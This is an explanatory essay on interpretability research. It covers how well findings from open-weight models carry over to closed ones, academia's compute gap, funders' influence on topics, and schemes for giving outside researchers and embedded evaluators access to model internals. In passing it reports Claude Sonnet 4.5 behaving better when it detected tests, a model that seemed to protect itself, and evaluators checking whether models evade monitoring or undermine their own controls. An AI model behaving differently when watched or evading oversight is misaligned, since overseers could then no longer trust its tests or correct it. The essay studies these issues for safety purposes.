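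Trott then tested a simpler case, heads that attend to the token just before the current one. For each head $h$ and each sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that the head gives from token $i$ to the one before it. Trott calculated this for nine seeds of four Pythia sizes at 16 points in training, using sentences from ten English stories. All of it ran on a 2022 Mac laptop.

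In all four model sizes, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. The larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing, especially between sizes, so a claim such as "layer 3 does this" is less likely to hold in other models than "some head does this by 2 billion tokens".

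This was an easy test, as Trott intended. All the models had the same design and training data, and the largest was less than a thousandth the size of today's biggest open models. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what the model uses them for.

Results are more mixed in studies that compare models from different developers. Lu and colleagues found an Assistant Axis in all three of their models, and Heidari and colleagues' probes worked in all six of theirs, but steering had a clear effect in one model and only a slight effect in another. The same method for finding a direction seems to work on many models, but researchers have to measure the direction's effect on behaviour separately in each one.

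Trott cites work that found similar circuits even in models trained on different languages. Trott also discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and see more data. If it is right, the biggest open and closed models should resemble each other more than small models do.

### Do the findings apply to closed models?

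In one direct comparison that supports the optimistic view, Anthropic's fellows traced in Gemma 2 2B the same Texas step that Anthropic had already found in Claude. Attacks that transfer from open to closed models support this view indirectly, since they suggest that the models share some weaknesses, though not necessarily the mechanisms behind them.

Sceptics of using open-weight models as stand-ins can point to rhyming. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan the whole line, while the Qwen models seemed to plan only its ending, so someone who had studied only Qwen would have expected Claude to plan less than it seemed to.

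The sceptical case also follows from Trott's framework. A researcher who wants to extend a finding from Llama to Claude doesn't know Claude's exact architecture, starting weights or training data, so can't say how closely the two models are related. Finding the mechanism in several open models is weaker evidence than it appears if their developers used similar data and methods. Some developers may also train open models on the output of closed ones (distillation), which Epoch AI discusses as a possible way to catch up. That would make the models behave more alike, but an open model can learn to give the same answers through a different computation.

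Open models may stand in well for closed ones on some mechanisms and less well on others. Copying earlier text and recalling facts come mostly from learning to predict large amounts of text, which every developer's training includes. Refusing requests, keeping to an assistant's character and recognising tests depend more on later training, where companies make different choices and disclose little. In OLMo, the choice between preference training and plain imitation alone determined whether the model could detect changes to its activations. Safety researchers care most about the behaviours that depend on later training, and open models are probably a weaker guide to those.

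Researchers can use an API to partly check whether a finding from open-weight models holds for a closed one. If larger Qwen models write "an" correctly because they have already chosen "accountant", a closed model with the same mechanism should get such sentences right too. Failure would be evidence that the closed model lacks the mechanism. Success would be weaker evidence that it has it, because the model could have learned from common phrases which article to use.

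## How do money and access affect which questions are studied?

Interpretability researchers often study models much weaker than the best ones they could download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built the shared service NDIF, measured this gap by recording the largest model studied in each of 184 papers on the internals of transformer models. They drew these papers from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field by Ferrando and colleagues, excluding surveys, tutorials, papers without experiments, anything published before 2019, and papers that covered only closed models, custom models or non-transformer architectures.

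They then compared the median size of these models with that of the open-weight models developers had released. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied one in 2019–2020 and 10.3 times as large in 2024, roughly the difference between a model with 70 billion weights and one with 7 billion. The ratio can rise without researchers moving to smaller models, if released models grow faster than studied ones.

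A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. Another measure is its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. In 60.6% of the surveyed papers since February 2023, researchers used models that scored below 40%, although stronger open-weight models existed. A small group of papers studied models that scored 70% or more.

The survey ends in 2024 and draws on one review's citations, which aren't a random sample of the field. A few models had no MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated one from models of similar size. Some delay in studying better models is unavoidable, since work on a paper that appeared in spring 2023 probably began before those models came out.

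Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed to run large models may partly explain the remaining gap. They built NNsight and NDIF to remove that difficulty, which gives them a reason to favour this explanation, but that incentive doesn't affect their counts. GPU memory alone can't account for the gap. Yi-34B, one of the stronger models in the survey, takes up 68 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on a single 80 GB GPU. But Yi-34B wasn't available in early 2023, and experiments that need gradients would take more memory.

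### What do later counts add?

Much of the field's work is newer than the survey. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. Two later reviews cover some of the same topics, but neither compares the size of the models studied with the size of the models released.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, up to July 2025, on what language models know about syntax. BERT, a model Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants account for 58%. Graichen and colleagues think BERT was probably used so often because it was available early, performed well and suited many questions. Most studies examined English and aspects of grammar that existing software handles easily, such as parts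 of speech and agreement.

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. It classifies each finding's evidence as interventional if researchers changed something inside the model and saw a different output, correlational if they measured and compared some quantity without changing the model, or observational if they only described a pattern.

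Most findings are correlational for both closed and open models, but most of the observational and interventional findings concern open models. *Modelpedia* explains that interventions often require a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for the heavily studied GPT models.

Access to weights makes interventions possible, but many researchers who have it don't intervene. Graichen and colleagues found interventional methods in only 19% of studies, even though anyone can download BERT. Correlational studies may take less time, or the researchers may have wanted to know only what a model represents.

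The *Modelpedia* figures are approximate. The team used one language model to extract the findings and another to check them, and covered only the roughly 15% of papers that looked most relevant. Graichen and colleagues checked their labels by hand, but the labels cover a single subject.

### The compute divide

The dependence on a few released models has a longer history. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Of the quarter that used the most compute for their time, academic labs built about 65% in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers built about 81%.

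Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, another leading conference. Groups that included company researchers reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other groups. Companies had more money, but they also had specialist engineers and easier access to data centres.

Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether the need for compute affected which topics academics studied by counting words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts from 25 areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. A 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

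Academics leaving expensive topics is only one possible cause of this correlation. A paper with even one company co-author does not count as academic-only, so closer collaboration with companies would produce the same pattern. Academics could also have taken jobs at companies and continued the same research there.

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics turned towards cheaper research and models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the total. Releasing a model can draw research towards it, but we can't tell from this count what those researchers would have studied without BERT. Some might have asked the same questions about another model.

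Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that governments provide computing for research that companies were likely to neglect, and they listed understanding large models first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run substantial interpretability teams, so companies have not neglected the field as a whole. The recommendation may still apply to interpretability research that doesn't help a company build or check its own models.

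### What do companies study?

Company researchers can examine the models that customers use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. All 27 authors are from Anthropic. They reported that Haiku plans rhymes, takes unstated intermediate steps when it answers questions, and uses some of the same circuits in different languages. Anthropic's post about this work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes a maths example in which Claude settles on the final number before finding steps that lead to it.

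However, Anthropic's researchers developed the method on a simpler, 18-layer model before they applied it to Haiku (see the companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A smaller model can therefore be the sensible place to start even for people with access to a commercial one.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and other Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to the theory that most brain processing is automatic, while a small part becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and flexible use. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary on a blog about the mind, the researchers claim that language models have developed something that works in a similar way.

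Their new tool, the Jacobian lens, finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. It measures how much each activation affects the model's eventual output on average across many contexts. In simplified form, the strength of the word $w$ in an activation $h$ is

$$s_w(h) = \left(\mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{\partial y_w}{\partial h}\right]\right)^{\!\top} h$$

where $y_w$ is the score the model later gives the word and $\mathbb{E}_c$ is the average over contexts. Averaging matters because an activation that raises a word's score in only one sentence may reflect something about that sentence. The lens needs gradients, so outsiders can compute it on a model they have downloaded but can't compute it on Claude.

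| Claim about Claude | What outsiders can learn from open models |
|---|---|
| It finds the state before naming the capital | Fellows found the same step in Gemma 2 2B |
| It plans a rhyme and fits the line to it | Qwen3 models seemed to plan only the ending |
| It can work backwards from an answer | Attribution graphs could test this in a model that shows the same behaviour |
| It has a set of concepts ready for report and reasoning | The Jacobian lens could show whether another model has one |

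These experiments test whether the methods and findings apply to other models. They can't show whether Anthropic's account of Claude is correct, because a different result might mean either that the models differ or that Anthropic made a mistake.

Outsiders can sometimes influence the experiments on Claude. Anthropic invited experts to comment on its report about a global workspace in language models, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, when the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

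This gave them more influence than most reviewers, without needing direct access to Claude's internals. But it depended on an invitation and on someone at Anthropic being willing to do the work. An independent researcher with a less interesting or less welcome question can't count on the same response.

### What do outsiders study?

Outsiders do much of the work on circuits in small models, on how mechanisms form during training, and on benchmarks, all of which they can study with the models they have. Trott could use a laptop to compare nine training runs of the same model because EleutherAI had published them all, and the fellows who studied introspection could find the training stage responsible for it because OLMo's checkpoints are public. Open models are also useful for benchmarks, since other groups need to run the same test.

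Outsiders have also increased the supply of ready-made features. Neuronpedia lists sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 under the names of individual researchers, alongside suites from companies such as Alibaba and Goodfire. David Chanin is listed as the contributor of five entries. A few people who train and share features can give everyone else more models to study.

The history of sparse autoencoders shows how much company and outside research overlap. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda credits their popularity to two papers that appeared at about the same time, a MATS project by Hoagy Cunningham and others, and an Anthropic paper that used a tiny one-layer model. Cunningham later worked at Anthropic, so a company can also take up outside ideas by hiring the people who had them.

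Criticism of sparse autoencoders also came from both sides. In March 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind reported that simple probes did much better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests when users tried new jailbreaks.

Chanin and Joseph Bloom had identified one of the underlying problems, which they call feature absorption. Suppose a model represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is *elephant*". Both are true of the word "elephant", but the autoencoder is trained to use as few features as possible, so it can leave out the "starts with E" feature and let the *elephant* feature imply the first letter. The "starts with E" feature then means "starts with E, except for *elephant*", which is hard for a person to interpret and misses some words it should detect. MATS researchers supervised by Nanda helped develop a version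 of the autoencoder that reduces the problem.

The DeepMind team's access gave it some advantages, including a company's computing budget, but the absorption problem also appears in open models. Outsiders can therefore test many general claims about a method, though they depend on the company to check what the method found in a particular closed model.

### Do funders choose the topics?

Anthropic says openly that it wants fellows' projects to fit its research priorities, and its mentors propose the initial ideas. The resulting interpretability projects often extend the company's own work:

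| Fellows' project | Earlier Anthropic research on the same subject |
|---|---|
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Planning in rhymes, Lindsey and colleagues |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Detection of added concepts in Claude |
| *AuditBench* | The auditing game by Marks and colleagues |

These are only some of the programme's projects, and well-known projects may be especially likely to build on well-known company papers. But together with how Anthropic proposes projects, they are good evidence that the fellowship affects what fellows work on during it.

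It is harder to show that the fellowship changes what people would otherwise have studied. Michael Hanna worked on circuits before he helped write circuit-tracer, and mentors probably prefer applicants who share their interests. Anthropic could have changed the details of Hanna's research without changing its general topic.

Mentors may influence which questions fellows study more than the organisation that pays them does. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about two MATS projects he supervised, one on improving sparse autoencoders and one on uncovering a secret word that a model had learned. Both match his own interests at Google DeepMind, though MATS provided the fellowships. A fellow with a different mentor could have received the same stipend for very different work.

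OpenAI doesn't name interpretability in its list of priorities, but its first fellows are still working on their projects, so it is too early to compare those projects with the list.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals asked for research on probes, alternatives to sparse autoencoders and better benchmarks. The call closed on 15 April, and the DeepMind team published its discouraging results in March. Coefficient Giving must have written the call before then, so it was probably not simply reacting to those results. Funders and researchers may have reached the same view from earlier evidence, and the order of events can't show who influenced whom.

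Company funding doesn't necessarily prevent critical findings. Anthropic's fellows contributed to *AuditBench*, which found that sparse autoencoders and other white-box tools often failed to help an auditor. This is reassuring about what fellows can publish, but we can learn little from it about projects that mentors never proposed. Programmes could investigate this by recording what applicants want to study before they see the mentors' ideas, then comparing it with what accepted and rejected applicants go on to do.

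### Why do researchers choose small models?

If the engineering explanation is right, researchers should move to larger models once they have enough computing power. Some do, but others still choose small ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests methods for finding circuits. Its experiments ran on H100 processors, yet three of its tasks use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 0.25 GB, or about 0.3% of an H100's memory.

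The reason is that earlier researchers had already worked out reference circuits for these tasks. In one, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with "Mary". The reference circuits make new methods easier to check, because a method that finds a different circuit may have failed. The other models in the study are also small. Some come from InterpBench, a benchmark in which each model has a known computation built in, so researchers have the correct answer before they start.

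Small models also make it affordable to repeat experiments. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* used 30 random seeds and allowed up to 30 minutes per instance for most experiments, so 30 instances would take at most 15 hours. The same number of repeats on a model a thousand times larger would need far more computing power. A researcher might be able to afford only one run, and then couldn't tell how much the result depended on chance.

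Convenience probably also affects which questions are studied. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, a free library that Nanda originally developed. It lets researchers save, change or remove activations in models such as GPT-2 with little code, and it reduces the need for large computing systems. Someone who learns the subject this way has a working experiment within hours, whereas running a model with a trillion weights requires several machines.

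It can be hard to tell whether researchers reuse a model out of habit or for a good scientific reason. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how models choose between a fact they know and a false statement in the prompt. The team used GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B because the original study had, then added the newer Llama 3.1 8B. If they had started with different models, they couldn't have told whether a different result came from the model or from a mistake in one of the studies.

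However, many reasonable decisions of this kind can leave a field with most of its evidence coming from a few models. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research had covered just three model families: one type of image model, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. They called it an open question how far the findings apply to other models.

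Small models aren't always easier to understand. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three kinds of circuit in six models. In models with grouped-query attention, a newer design in which several attention heads share part of their computation, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and disabling those heads reliably broke the behaviour. In models of similar size with the older design, which GPT-2 also uses, the circuits were more spread out and changed more with the input.

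Six models are too few to rule out other causes, such as differences in training data. But if the result holds up, a researcher looking for a clean circuit might do better with a larger, newer model than with GPT-2. The project's acknowledgments list the rental company RunPod as a source of computing resources, so this kind of comparison doesn't require owning a large cluster.

Researchers would also lose less by working on small models if they could carry the results over to large ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tried this on 110 pairs of models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models in a pair and fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's. In its simplest form, this means finding the matrix $W$ that minimises

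$$\sum_x \lVert W h_A(x) - h_B(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ are the two models' activations for prompt $x$. If $v_A$ is a direction linked to refusal in the first model, $Wv_A$ is the predicted direction in the second. Armstrong and colleagues checked the refusal direction by adding it to the second model's activations and removing it. They also transferred directions for detecting correct answers and sentiment.

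How well a direction transferred depended on the prompts used to fit the map. For example, a map fitted on cooking questions might not cover the activations involved in refusing a request for a weapon. Armstrong and colleagues devised a label-free score that tracks how much of the original effect will carry over, and tested it in more than 16,000 runs.

Transferring directions between models makes it more attractive to develop a tool on a small model, but researchers still need access to the model they transfer to. They must read its activations to fit the map between the two, so outside researchers can't use the method to transfer a direction to Claude or GPT. Armstrong and colleagues moved directions between models, which is simpler than showing that two models use the same circuit.

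None of these studies measures how much each explanation contributes. Researchers could test the engineering explanation by comparing what groups studied before and after they began using NDIF. If engineering difficulty was the main obstacle, these groups should have moved to larger models more often than similar groups without it. But researchers who already wanted to study large models would be more likely to sign up, so giving some applicants early access at random would be a better test.

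### Should researchers choose problems by usefulness?

Nanda used to hope that researchers could understand almost everything important in a model. One of his early papers encouraged this. He had trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and found that it represented numbers as waves and combined them using trigonometry. One of the identities that makes this possible is

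$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

The network had learned a complete and unexpected algorithm, and a person could work it out from the weights. Nanda now thinks large models are too messy to understand this fully. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a small chance of an enormous benefit to a high chance of a medium one.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Nanda proposes starting from a safety problem and choosing a measurable task that stands in for it. His main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in Anthropic's tests partly because it detected that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared prompts about tests with prompts about real users to find a direction in the model's activations. When they subtracted it, the model seemed less likely to treat a prompt as a test, so they could rerun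 their safety tests without a full account of how the model worked.

Nanda's team explores promising subjects out of curiosity, but aims to limit this to about two weeks before looking for a task that can show whether the team has learned anything true and useful. He also recommends trying simple methods first. When the team investigated a model that seemed to be protecting itself, reading its written reasoning and varying the prompt were enough to show that the model was confused.

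Some researchers answer that basic research produced the useful tools. Sparse autoencoders came from an attempt to break down a model's activations completely, and Nanda agrees that they help when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Others expect ambitious methods to overtake simple ones in a few more years. Nanda accepts that they could be right but points out that their claim is hard to disprove, since supporters can always ask for another year.

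The disagreement over whether to pursue full understanding or better practical tools depends partly on odds nobody knows. Suppose full understanding would be worth 100 and has a 5% chance of success, while better practical tools would be worth 10 and have a 60% chance. The expected value is then 5 for full understanding and 6 for practical tools. If the chance of full understanding were 7%, its expected value would rise to 7, making it the better choice. A field with many researchers can also support both approaches, and Barez and colleagues list them as two of six orientations in current research.

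Basic work on addition or induction heads needs little money and no company's permission, but pragmatic work often needs a model capable enough to show the problem. Nanda says that some pragmatic questions only became possible to study within the past year. Open models are now strong enough for some of these questions. Heidari and colleagues, for instance, used a method much like Anthropic's on models they had downloaded.

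Other practical questions depend on records that companies keep. Nanda's team has been reading what Gemini 3 wrote during reinforcement learning to look for strange behaviour. Outsiders can't do this for Gemini, and even OLMo's developers didn't release the answers it generated at that stage. So if funders reward only work that is directly useful for the strongest models, they will favour researchers who work at the companies or know people there.

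Short grants could also favour practical work. A two-week exploration fits into a four-month fellowship, while someone trying to understand a whole algorithm may spend four months without a clear result. MATS's longer extensions and Residency give researchers more time, but no published comparison shows whether people with longer funding choose more basic questions. Even if they do, the reason may be that people who already want to do basic research apply for longer positions.

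## Why do companies withhold internals, and how could they grant access?

Outside researchers can't read Gemini's training records or trace circuits in Claude because Google and Anthropic keep this material private. The companies worry that outsiders could copy or misuse a model, or pass its design to competitors. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

A rival with a copy of the weights would have most of what the company paid to train. Keeping the weights on the company's own servers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because activations and output probabilities carry information about the weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023) write in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights without significant difficulty. Charnock and colleagues say only that such access might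 allow this, and add that probabilities alone can reveal details such as the width of a model's layers. This may be one reason current closed models don't offer the probabilities that Michaelov and colleagues want.

Companies already accept some risk of copying when they sell access to their models, since a rival can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's replies. Access to internals would add to this risk.

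Trade secrets cover more than the weights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Bucknall and Trager say even a model's size can be sensitive, because it gives other developers a target. An evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

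One worry is misuse. A version of a model that never refuses is useful for testing the model's abilities, but it would also help someone plan a cyberattack. This worry applies most directly to such versions and to fine-tuning, and many interpretability projects need neither.

The staff time required grows with the number of outsiders given access. If vetting and supporting one project takes 40 hours, ten projects a year would take 400 hours, but 500 would take 20,000, the work of about ten full-time employees. Anthropic already receives thousands of applications a month for API credits, so many people would probably apply for access to internals, which is more valuable. This gives companies a reason to work with a few organisations instead of many individuals.

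### What did researchers say they needed?

Bucknall and Trager classified 66 AI safety papers by how their authors had reached the models they studied, and interviewed 12 researchers. Interpretability and evaluation (testing what models can do) differed sharply:

| How the researchers reached the model | Interpretability papers | Evaluation papers |
|---|---|---|
| They or their organisation had built it | 14 | 5 |
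| It was open | 9 | 2 |
| Through an API | 0 | 5 |
| A combination | 2 | 3 |

The sample favours company research because it began with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. But the count of zero is hardly surprising, since APIs didn't offer the access most interpretability methods require.

In the interviews, seven researchers, all based mainly at universities, said access could decide whether they did a project. One gave the example of variable binding, in which a user tells a model that $x$ and $y$ stand for certain words and then keeps using the letters. The best closed models did this easily and the open ones struggled, so the researcher doubted it was worth looking for the mechanism in an open model. Open models have improved greatly since then, but the same difficulty can arise with any ability that appears first in closed models.

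Asked what interpretability required, one researcher answered "you'd need everything". Others thought that an API could support some experiments without revealing the activations themselves.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a research API with output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, related models of different sizes and more information about training. They left out reading and changing internals because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. This omission mattered little to interpretability researchers in 2023, since most of them were working on very small models. Immaturity is a weaker reason now that Anthropic's own researchers trace circuits in commercial models, but internals are as sensitive as before.

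### Graded access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for people who test models for dangerous abilities:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies, written reasoning, checkpoints and versions without safety training | Summaries of training topics and internal tests, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| 2 | Also output probabilities, sampling settings and fine-tuning | Also how the company ran its tests | At least 20 working days |
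| 3 | Also activations, gradients and custom training objectives | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 working days |

They consider level 2 clearly within companies' reach and level 3 experimental. Most interpretability work would need level 3, so a company could adopt everything they call feasible today and outside researchers still couldn't use probes on its models.

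Charnock and colleagues argue that safeguards from other industries could make deeper access acceptable. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders run experiments through an API, or have them work on site. It can also set accounts to expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the task requires, and log every operation. Confidentiality agreements and personnel screening add legal and physical protection. Some more advanced tools are not ready for routine use. For example, secure enclaves, which process data in a protected part of a computer, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

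Setting up these safeguards takes staff time. The proposal's remedies are shared standards, which would shorten negotiations, and a dedicated contact person at each company. Both would help a company working with ten evaluators more than one working with hundreds of separate researchers.

Someone also has to decide which researchers to trust with access. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board, independent of the company's own research, that would weigh each project's benefits against its risks and grant only the access it needs. They acknowledge that fair criteria would be hard to write. Relying on institutional affiliation would make vetting easier but exclude unaffiliated researchers.

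In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, with more access for audits meant to give more confidence. A few members of the audit team could view particularly sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain from more auditing.

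### One patching experiment on a closed model

No such service exists for individual researchers, but activation patching shows how one might work. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a closed model stores the information that makes it answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and "Sacramento" when the city is Oakland.

1. The researcher submits the two prompts, the places to patch and the numbers they want back. A board approves the project, and the researcher signs a contract.
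2. They write and debug the code on an open-weight model. The nonprofit OpenMined has proposed a similar arrangement for audits, in which auditors develop their code on mock versions of a system.
3. They send the experiment to the company as a list of permitted operations, much as NNsight does for NDIF. The company's server rejects anything else.
4. The server runs the Dallas prompt and stores its activations. It then runs the Oakland prompt many times, each time replacing the activations at one layer and token with those from the Dallas run.
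5. It returns one score per run, deletes the activations and records what it did.

The score compares the two answers. If $\Delta = \log p(\text{Austin}) - \log p(\text{Sacramento})$, the effect of patching layer $\ell$ at token $i$ is

$$R_{\ell,i} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{Oakland}}}{\Delta_{\text{Dallas}} - \Delta_{\text{Oakland}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 3 for the Dallas prompt, −3 for the Oakland prompt and 1.5 after patching, then $R$ is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The copied activations have shifted the model's output three-quarters of the way from Sacramento to Austin.

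Researchers can run experiments of this kind without seeing any activations. Bucknall and Trager point out that changing internals and inspecting them are separate permissions, and one of their interviewees thought such experiments could work with the activations hidden. For a model with 80 layers of width 8,192 and a 20-token prompt, the server would return 1,600 scores, one for each layer and token. At two bytes each, the scores would take up about 3 KB, while the activations behind them would take up 26 MB.

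Some information would still leak. A full grid of scores shows how many layers the model has, and an experiment on single attention heads would show how many heads it has. Another interviewee thought that any such service would give away a lot about the architecture. The company could instead return average scores for ten bands of depth. The researcher would then learn, for example, that the information sits about 60% of the way through the model, but not in which layer. Relative depth may be enough for comparing models.

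Small leaks can also add up over thousands of experiments, so the company would probably limit how many experiments researchers can run, round the scores and watch for unusual patterns. Rounding would have little effect on a patching study that looks for large effects, but it could hide the small contributions of many components acting together.

The findings may also be sensitive. A paper that locates the part of a model that triggers refusals might help someone defeat the model's safeguards. The company would have a legitimate reason to review the paper before publication, but it could use the same review to hold back an embarrassing result.

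The researcher would have to trust that the server ran the experiment on the stated model. They could compare the unpatched answers with those from the public API, which would expose a careless substitution but not a careful one. Exploratory work would suffer most under these rules, because a researcher who must name every output in advance can't look around for something unexpected.

### Who has deeper access now?

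Outside evaluators have more access than the public, but in January 2026 that access rarely included a model's internals. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart several versions of the filters that guard their models, along with details of the filters' design and scores. This gave the institutes deep access to the safeguards around a model rather than to its activations.

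METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has unusually broad access across companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. This access helps METR judge risks but would not let anyone train a probe.

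Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't list what that includes. It describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least their level 1, though they accept that others could interpret it differently. In their reading, companies may offer activations to avoid underestimating a model. These terms concern tests for serious risks, so they would be little help to someone studying, for example, how a model plans a rhyme.

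In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since started:

| Evaluator | Host | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| METR | OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
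| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, for six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals, mainly during training |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the more generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space, and that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

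The exception for architecture would matter more to an interpretability researcher than to a risk assessor. METR can probably report whether Claude tried to evade monitoring without saying how many layers the model has. A paper on circuits usually names the layers and attention heads involved, so the exception could keep part of the result out of the paper.

METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open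 letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced its four partners on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or reveals intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

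Critics say these terms give evaluators far less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute that the groups can't read internal messages, which an ordinary employee could do.

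### Does this reach individuals, or interpretability?

The partnerships are with organisations, and neither company has announced an equivalent programme that individuals can apply to. A researcher could gain access by joining METR or Apollo Research and still be independent of the company that built the model, but they would work on the agreed assessment rather than a question of their own.

Much of the new access also covers information more than internals. Charnock and colleagues classify both sampling from checkpoints and reading a model's reasoning as black-box access. METR's staff at Anthropic could read Claude's activations only if the tools they share with the company's risk assessment teams allow it.

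Goodfire is the clear exception. OpenAI says Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse model internals (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This goes further than anything Charnock and colleagues found in January. It shows a company will let outsiders study the internals of its closed models when it trusts them and wants the results.

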